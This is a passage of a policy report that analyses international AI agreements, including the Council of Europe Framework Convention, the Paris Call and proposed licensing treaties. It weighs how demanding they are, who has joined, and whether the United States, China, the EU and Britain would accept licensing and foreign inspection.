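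A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of people pledge money towards avoiding a shared loss. When members reviewed one another's pledges, the groups set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions hardly changed. The players were strangers in a short game, whereas governments face voters and meet every year. Still, the result is a reason to judge the Paris Agreement by countries' actions rather than their pledges.

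### A Paris-style agreement for AI

A Paris-style AI agreement would let each government write its own plan for licensing frontier developers, but would require the government to publish the plan, report on it and strengthen it at fixed intervals. A related proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), would begin with a broad convention and add protocols on specific problems later. Climate negotiations began the same way, and binding targets came into force 13 years after the UNFCCC.

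The main argument for national pledges is that they could bring in both the United States and China. The climate agreements partly support this, since the US Senate would not accept binding limits that exempted China under Kyoto, while both countries joined Paris. But the American president could join Paris without Congress partly because existing laws allowed some regulation of emissions. A full licensing system for AI would probably need a new statute. A president could pledge such a system and then fail to get the statute passed, or a successor could drop the pledge.

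The small number of important AI states further weakens the case for pledge-and-review, which does well in Harstad's model because it draws in scores of countries whose efforts add up. If only three states matter, all three would join even at *w* = 1, and each would gain 2. With pledges at *w* = 0.1, each would gain only 0.38. With five states, the better design depends on *w*, the weight they give one another's interests. Pledges at *w* = 0.5 would bring in all five and give each a gain of 6, but at *w* = 0.1 each would gain about 1.5, less than each of the three members of the stricter treaty would gain.

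Harstad did not design the model for AI, and real AI states are far from identical. If Washington and Beijing would both reject any negotiated limit, weak pledges would still be better than nothing. But the calculation undermines the idea that Paris's large membership is a reason to copy it. A hundred pledges from countries without frontier developers would not add up the way a hundred national emission cuts do.

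The Paris Agreement has countries submit new pledges every five years, which would be much too slow for AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match a model's performance five years later with about 1/243 of the computation. If a government pledged to license training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and kept that threshold for five years, developers could by then match the models it had meant to cover with about 4 × 10²² FLOP and no licence. However, the Paris text lets a country strengthen its target at any time, and an AI agreement could require yearly updates. Pledges are also easier to update than Kyoto's targets, because a government can change its own plan without waiting for three quarters of the parties to accept an amendment.

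Review also depends on comparing what countries promise with what they do. Emissions are fairly easy to count, since governments keep records of the coal, oil and gas burned. But climate pledges are hard to compare, because countries use different base years and measures, and some make their targets depend on foreign aid. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, governments again failed to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

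Tørstad and Wiborg, in *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, attribute the vagueness of pledges partly to real uncertainty and partly to strategy, because a vague promise is harder to break. AI pledges would suffer from both, since a government that wants to protect its leading developer could use the immaturity of safety tests as an excuse to promise only "appropriate" testing.

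Governments could instead pledge specific actions that other countries could check, such as licensing every training run above a stated size, publishing each refusal and admitting foreign inspectors within two weeks of a request. But a regulator that approved every application, however weak the evidence of safety, would have no refusals to publish and could still keep all of these promises.

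## How demanding existing and proposed AI agreements are, and who has joined

Three recent AI agreements have signatories: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. None is known to require a licence for any AI system. Researchers have drafted far stricter treaties, but no government has adopted one.

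### What the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Under the text (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also ensure that people can complain when an AI system violates their rights, and can learn enough about the system to contest its decisions.

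Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a licence. It says parties must require testing before an AI system's first use, but only "where appropriate". Each party decides when testing is appropriate, and the article sets no standard that a system must pass. Parties must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but need not do either.

A licence to train a frontier model would fall largely outside the convention. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that civil society groups wanted firm duties during research and development, but government officials feared that such rules would stifle innovation. A party can still license training, because the convention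 sets only minimum requirements.

The convention's other components of depth are weak too. National bodies oversee compliance, although they must be independent and have adequate powers. Governments report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about the convention, they negotiate. The convention provides for no foreign inspections or sanctions.

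Hoxtell points out that the convention applies existing rights to AI and creates no new ones. Its depth is close to zero for a state that already has strong human rights law and an AI statute. A state with neither might have to set up an oversight body and a complaints procedure, which is a real change but has little to do with frontier developers.

### How negotiators traded depth for members

The negotiators openly discussed the tradeoff between depth and breadth. They used "depth" to mean how precise and prescriptive the text would be. This differs slightly from the definition of Downs and colleagues, since a precise rule may require nothing new. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few.

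They gave up little by holding that preference. The EU was writing its AI Act at the time, and complying with the act would also satisfy the convention. A weak treaty would not loosen any rule inside the EU, and it could include countries that a strong one might have kept out.

The hardest argument was about private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover them by default but to let governments exempt them. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for AI used by public bodies or companies working for them, because Congress had not given the government wider powers. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the United States.

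The final text mostly follows the American position. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice, a requirement the Commission insisted on, and it can change its declaration at any time.

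Strictly, this is a duty with almost no fixed content, though Hoxtell calls it an exemption for most private activity. A government could probably argue that voluntary guidelines were an appropriate measure, and the other parties would have no clear standard for disputing that. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the main duties to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

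The two sides reversed roles on national security, which the United States wanted the convention to cover. One reason was that any government might one day seek to join. American officials reasoned that countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, could not become parties if they refused duties on national security. The Commission had no mandate to agree. EU governments had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and wanted the same exclusion in the convention.

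The EU's position prevailed, so a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that, according to the official commentary, the security exemption applies to these activities regardless of the type of entity carrying them out. A private developer working for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the convention.

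The American argument about China complicates the usual account of the tradeoff between breadth and depth. In the models of Barrett and of Stone and colleagues, losing members is an unwelcome effect of making a treaty stricter. The United States, however, wanted a stricter rule partly because it would keep some states out.

The United States and the EU, the two leading negotiators, also each won an exemption that matched their own law. American law gave officials little power over private AI companies, and EU law left national security to the member states. With both exemptions in the text, neither side had to change much. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that the setting of the negotiations shaped how the treaty covers public and private actors.

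Civil society groups objected that most of the risks come from the private sector. They did win some stricter obligations, including the Article 16 requirement to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Who has signed the convention, and whom it binds

Twenty states and the EU had signed the convention by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, so the signatures cover 47 states. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are the only Council of Europe members not covered. The non-member states that signed are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

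Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, and at least three of the five must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

The first international treaty designed to create binding duties on AI is not yet in force, so it binds nobody. For the same reason, the EU is not yet legally a party, although the Council of Europe's website lists it under "Parties".

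The Framework Convention's slow start is some evidence against the idea that light duties bring members quickly. It has received one of the five ratifications it needs in just over two years, whereas the Paris Agreement received the 55 it needed in under eleven months. Parliaments may have had more urgent business, since a government gains little by hurrying to ratify a treaty that changes little.

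Hoxtell expects the convention to enter into force eventually, but considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify it under President Trump. If the United States does not ratify, the concession on private companies will have secured its signature without binding it to the convention, and the weaker text will still apply to the other parties.

Widening the membership could also be harder than it sounds. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in drafting the convention can join only by invitation, although Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state. Under Article 31, the organisation can issue an invitation only after the convention is in force and only if every party agrees, so a single party could keep China out. Six non-member states that did take part in the drafting, including Australia and Mexico, can sign without an invitation but have not.

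Adding licensing later by amendment would be just as hard, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Willing parties could instead negotiate a separate agreement. The preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues, similar to the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement that the UNFCCC led to.

The Council of Europe also offers practical help, which Bernauer and colleagues found to be strongly associated with higher membership in environmental treaties. It worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to develop a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. In June 2025 it trained about 100 people from 30 countries to use the method. But any state can use the method without signing the convention, so the help gives governments little reason to ratify.

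### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the Paris Call

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organisation will be based in Shanghai, and China says its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI.

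Stan's account mentions no duty to regulate developers, let alone license them. On that evidence, the agreement is shallow, because members join a new forum but can carry on as before. It could become more demanding over time. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and, as Scholefield and colleagues note, the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded the agency's mandate in 1968. An organisation with an office, a staff and regular meetings can take on harder tasks if its members want it to.

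None of the Shanghai organisation's founding members named by Stan has signed the Framework Convention. Serbia is the most striking case because it belongs to the Council of Europe and took part in drafting the convention. The division is not complete, since Brazil joined the Shanghai organisation after showing interest in observing the Council of Europe's AI committee.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a declaration, so it has signatories but no parties. The signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. No government has to refuse a model that does badly in testing, so the testing is not a form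 of licensing.

| Agreement | Legal form | Who has joined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Treaty, not in force in October 2026 | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Signed | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty founding an organisation | 29 countries have signed | No | Signed |
| Paris Call | Declaration | 6 countries and 10 companies have signed | No | No |

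Unlike the two treaties, the Paris Call contains promises made by leading developers themselves, so it could affect their conduct before any country passes a law. But the developers can withdraw their promises without breaking any law.

### What governments are seeking next

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. It wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would rest on four commitments:

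- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The commitments do not mention licences. The third commitment could still be fairly deep if the experts had access to unreleased models and could publish what they found. It would add little to what some companies already do if each developer chose its own experts and decided what to show them. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, and these may show which version the government has in mind.

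The first commitment is easy to sign as a political principle, but it would be the most demanding of all if governments took it literally. Nobody can yet guarantee that people will always be able to control the most capable systems, so a binding version might stop some development altogether.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Framework Convention took about two years to negotiate among far fewer governments, most of which already shared a human rights court. A framework that almost every state could accept within a year would probably have to postpone the hard questions.

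### Three stricter proposals

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, comes closest to a full licensing system. The campaign group ControlAI promotes the plan, which begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Below the moratorium's threshold, national regulators would license large training runs, large data centres, and major new uses of models they had already approved. A government would therefore have to regulate the companies that supply computing power as well as the developers that use it. For a country that hosts data centres but has no frontier developer, the treaty would be much deeper than one that licensed only training.

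*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, argues that any global system depends on reaching a deal with China, and that the plan would probably struggle there because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. A licensing system needs a regulator independent enough to refuse a powerful applicant, and a treaty cannot create that independence just by requiring a regulator to exist. The same doubt could arise in any country whose government treats its leading developer as a national asset.

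Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". It would apply to all models above a computation threshold, including those developed by governments or for military use. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test advanced models, would set the threshold. They would also examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

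In practice, this would be close to a licence. A developer could start training without permission, but the institutes could halt the work at each check and would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable. States would also have to arrange audits of developers' security and management, and make cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation those customers use.

The treaty would need the United States and China as parties. The plan relies on a network of safety institutes that accept one another's test results, because an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country. In early 2025, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The United States and China would have to trust each other's examiners or let an international body check them.

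The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes beyond licensing. Parties would ban new training runs above an upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, with no option to apply for a licence, and would prohibit anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers whose smaller runs needed approval could use only techniques on an approved list.

Parties would also have to restrict research. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computation would fail if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. Governments would therefore ban work that could lead towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work.

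The table compares the last two proposals with the Framework Convention on the five components of depth.

| Component | Framework Convention | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems need approval | None | Models above a threshold set by safety institutes, including military ones | Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP; larger runs are banned |
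| How strict the criteria are | Risk assessment, with testing "where appropriate" | Examiners must be convinced that the risk is acceptable | Approved techniques only, under monitoring |
| Who decides | National authorities | A network of safety institutes | Coalition authorities, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| What outsiders may inspect | Periodic government reports | Chip transfers and data centres, with on-site inspections | Chips, training runs and researchers |
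| What follows a breach | Negotiation | A pause for the developer; no fixed penalty for the state | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

Scholefield and colleagues also review drafts with different controls. Trager and colleagues would require companies to hold a licence for training above a set amount of computation, and cloud companies could refuse to serve those without one. Tolga Bilge's draft would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil would have parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold.

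The Scher draft would require even countries without an AI industry to find and register their chips, restrict certain research, and support measures against states outside the agreement. Such countries would have to do almost nothing to join an ordinary licensing treaty.

It also needs more members than any other proposal. Its drafters estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. They conclude that an effective halt must cover every country, but they would start with the United States and China, which would govern the agreement through a council in which each had a veto.

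Scher and colleagues do not expect the draft's depth to keep its membership small. They believe the two powers could attract nearly all other states through their influence, benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions where necessary. The outcome they predict has no close precedent. The two powers would first have to agree with each other, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither yet has the political will. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding duties in stages.

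### Whether the pattern fits the tradeoff

AI agreements appear to show a trade-off between breadth and depth. No demanding agreement has any members, and those that countries have joined require little of them. The AI texts that cover the most countries are not binding. Hoxtell notes that the UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI applies to all of UNESCO's 194 members, and that 48 countries and the EU have adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

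Most of this evidence is weak. UNESCO's recommendation applies to states that had already joined the organisation for other reasons, so they did not each have to decide to join it. *A Narrow Path* and the Scher draft have no members because they are researchers' proposals that governments have not negotiated, so no government has had the chance to sign or refuse them.

Rivalry between blocs explains much of the membership, regardless of depth. China was not part of the Framework Convention negotiations, so its absence is not a rejection of the convention's duties on companies or national security. Heavy duties are unlikely to be the reason the United States is staying out of an organisation based in Shanghai. If depth were the main obstacle, at least one of these undemanding agreements should include both countries.

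The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a British summit in November 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed another statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Neither statement was legally binding, so a difference in depth can hardly explain the change in who signed.

The negotiations over the Framework Convention are better evidence for the tradeoff, because governments removed duties to gain a particular member. But American negotiators had an incentive to say they could not sign a stronger text, whether or not that was true. Hoxtell's account relies partly on interviews with people involved, who may have believed this claim even if it was only a bargaining position. If the United States never ratifies, the reason may be a change of president more than anything in the treaty.

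The EU's ratification fits the theory best. The EU, whose own law already satisfied the convention, is the only signatory to have ratified it so far, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. But this is a single case, and the EU had also spent years promoting the convention.

Britain's attempt to reach a G20 agreement could help distinguish between the two explanations, because the United States and China would be negotiating the same text. If both accepted general commitments but one objected to letting independent experts examine unreleased models, depth would be the more likely explanation. If they could not agree even on general commitments, weakening the text further would probably not help.

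## Which AI states would stay out of a demanding licensing treaty

Suppose a demanding treaty required every party to make developers obtain one licence before training a model above a set amount of computation and another before releasing it. Developers would need positive evidence of safety, and foreign inspectors could visit data centres and read training records. No government has yet had to accept or refuse such a treaty, so any list of states likely to stay out must be inferred from laws, public statements and interests.

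A treaty's depth depends on what a state already does, so a government that reviews models before release would find a requirement to do so easy to meet. It might still refuse to let a rival's officials into its data centres.

### The United States

The United States has more frontier AI to license than any other country. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the country had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its data on AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total and stopped in March 2025.

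Congress has passed no licensing law, but in 2026 the federal government began to intervene in model releases. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice.

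If so, a treaty that required licences before release would be shallower for the United States than one would expect from its statutes. But the current arrangement leaves officials free to decide when and on what grounds to intervene. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A treaty with common criteria would remove much of that freedom and let foreign governments question decisions that the American public cannot examine.

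Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A treaty might contain these duties, but the companies' promises are voluntary, so the companies or a later president could drop them.

Three proposals in Congress would put more into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how close they come to a licence:

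- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

None had become law by 4 December. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the treaty's duty to license releases would add little for the United States. Training licences and visits by foreign inspectors would still be new.

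President Trump's statements on AI regulation have been mixed. In September he called warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence a hoax. In early November, Reuters reported, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

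The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, where the other version has "robust". The difference matters for a treaty because a president who dislikes robust regulation would also resist licensing at home, while one who dislikes globalist regulation might accept a domestic licence but refuse to answer to an international body for it.

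The United States would probably lose the most from foreign inspection. Its companies have the most valuable code and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and its government believes that China is stealing from them. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies. An administration with this view is unlikely to admit inspectors from a body in which China has a say.

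On this evidence, the United States would stay out of a demanding treaty while Trump is president. That judgement would change if Congress passed a law requiring approval before release, or if an accident led the president's party to support binding rules. The next president, who takes office in January 2029, might also take a different view.

### Treaty approval in the US Senate

A US president who wanted to join a licensing treaty would still need the Senate's approval. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part. Neither party has that many seats, so the treaty would need support from both. The Senate cannot act alone either, because the president decides whether to submit a treaty and whether to ratify it afterwards.

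The US Senate has approved some demanding arms treaties and rejected others. It approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. Opponents would have the same doubt about a licensing treaty if a developer could hide a training run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it allows international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions. One of them forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. A law Congress passed the next year lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

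This precedent shows that American companies can tolerate foreign inspectors under a treaty that both parties support. It also suggests that such a treaty may need a national security exception. If the Senate attached a similar one to an AI treaty, a president could use it to keep inspectors out of the data centres that other governments most wanted to see. China would presumably claim the same right.

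A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. But an executive agreement cannot by itself give a regulator power to refuse licences to private companies. Congress could grant that power and approve the agreement in one ordinary law, as it has done with trade deals. The law would need a majority in the House and normally 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, which is still easier than getting the 67 Senate votes for a treaty.

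Senators would probably also insist that China accept equal duties. They took that position on climate policy before Kyoto, and the case is stronger in AI, where China is the main competitor. Easier terms for China could therefore lose the Senate votes the United States needs to join.

### China

China is the only other country with several developers close to the frontier. Its companies publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. China's weakness is hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced American chip China could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China's own chips were probably "many years behind", according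 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chinese developers already need the state's consent before they offer most chatbots to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and the regulator can delay a service until it is satisfied. In practice this works much like a licence to release, so China would have to change less than the United States to meet a treaty's requirement for such licences.

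The Chinese rules differ from a frontier licence in two respects. They exempt AI that a company researches or develops but does not offer to the public in China, so nobody needs permission to train a large model. And the official standard for the assessments lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A treaty would require the existing system to add tests of whether a model could help build weapons or escape human control, but its officials are already used to refusing companies.

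Stricter release criteria could hurt China more than its domestic record suggests. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a regulator that demanded strong evidence of safety might refuse to license any open release. American developers would lose little, because they mostly keep their weights secret. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes China's strategy as dependent on wide adoption of open, affordable models. Beijing could reasonably see such a criterion as written to favor its competitors.

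China would probably resist foreign inspection more than any other part of the treaty. Inspectors who counted chips would learn how advanced China's chip industry was and whether Chinese companies held American chips that they were not supposed to have. US prosecutors and security agencies would want to know both. The inspectors would also see how the Chinese state uses AI for security.

China allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect part of its civil nuclear industry, and it accepts inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But neither industry was the main field of competition with the United States when China agreed to the inspections. The chemical treaty also applied the same rules to both countries, whereas AI inspections would begin while American export controls still limited which chips China could buy.

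Inspection would matter a great deal in China because a national licence may not control what happens locally. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories from national air pollution rules by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that brings money and prestige to a province could expect similar protection, and other parties to the treaty would know this.

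China publicly favours international cooperation on AI and has founded an organisation for it in Shanghai. After the leaders' summit in September, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November President Xi Jinping said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. These statements are compatible with a treaty of any depth, so they give little indication of whether China would accept a demanding one.

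China would most likely accept a duty to license its own developers but would refuse intrusive inspections. That judgement would be tested directly if Washington offered to relax chip controls in return for inspections, or if Beijing let foreign experts examine an unreleased Chinese model even once.

### What Trump and Xi agreed, and whom each side blames

Trump and Xi discussed AI at meetings in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the end of the Washington summit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered the steps important.

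*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing the agreement in almost the same words. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal.

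The United States had proposed the alert system a few days earlier and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This made agreement easier but postponed the issue on which the two governments are furthest apart. A licensing treaty could hardly avoid that issue, since most proposals use chips to find out who is training what.

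Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. Either side may have chosen its emphasis for an audience at home.

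None of this restricts what a developer may train or release, so its depth for frontier developers is close to zero. The planned exchange on testing is the most relevant part for licensing, because two regulators that had compared their methods for a year or two would find it easier to write common criteria.

The American and Chinese governments each say that the other is the obstacle to a more demanding agreement. The American government says that China uses "aggressive, malicious" means to try to extract the abilities of American models, and that regulation would help China catch up. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". Bessent said in November that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems.

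In the Chinese account, the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower development, cooperation with China and continued US chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the proposals a Cold War playbook.

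Both accounts have some basis. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese customers from using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If Chinese companies do copy American models on a large scale, American officials have good reason to fear that inspectors might pass on what they learn. But each account also lets a government decline a treaty by pointing to its rival's conduct, without saying whether it would accept the duties itself.

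The two accounts differ on what China would do if the chip controls ended. According to the Chinese account, China would become much more willing to accept inspections, while according to the American account, it would take the chips and still refuse. Washington has not offered to end the controls, so nobody knows which account is right.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has few frontier developers but a market that American and Chinese companies want to serve. It is also home to ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

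The EU's AI Act brings the union closer to a demanding treaty than any other large jurisdiction outside China. Companies that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

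However, the act lets a developer release a model without prior permission once it has met its duties, and the Commission can intervene later. The act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer could largely avoid it by using a powerful model only internally. A licensing treaty would require developers to get approval first, including for training and internal use.

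Letting someone else decide would be less of a change for most EU members than for other states. France and Germany have already given the Commission, rather than their own regulators, the main authority over these models. Military coverage would probably be the hardest concession for them, since they have kept national security out of both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. A treaty that covered military models would need each national government's consent as well as the EU's.

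The EU would therefore probably join a demanding treaty for civilian AI, unless its companies had to meet stricter rules than American competitors outside the treaty. If the EU weakened the AI Act's duties for the largest models, that would be a clear sign that this judgement was wrong, because it would show that governments feared losing ground even under the existing rules.

Britain has expertise in frontier AI but no law that places specific duties on its developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading American companies. Those companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot block a release. The licence itself would therefore be the deepest component of the treaty for Britain, since Parliament would have to create both the offence and the regulator.

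Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement on AI, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In September he said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China, together with the institute's expertise, could make the country an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

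A government that waits for other countries before it legislates has no domestic law to show them, and it can always blame the lack of an agreement for the lack of a bill. Britain also depends on American companies for most of the models its institute tests, so it has a strong reason not to join a treaty that the United States opposes. If Burnham introduced a licensing bill before the G20 agreed on anything, Britain would look much more likely to join a strict treaty without the United States.

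### France, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states

These states matter less for the models they have built than for what they supply. The last column of the table is inference.

| State | Weight in frontier AI | Rules at home | Component likely to cost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, the best-known European developer, and plentiful nuclear power for data centres | The EU's AI Act | Coverage of military models |
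| Japan | Materials and machines for making chips | A 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no fines | Strict criteria with real penalties |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory used in AI chips, and several developers | A 2026 law with safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | A lower threshold that covered its own developers |
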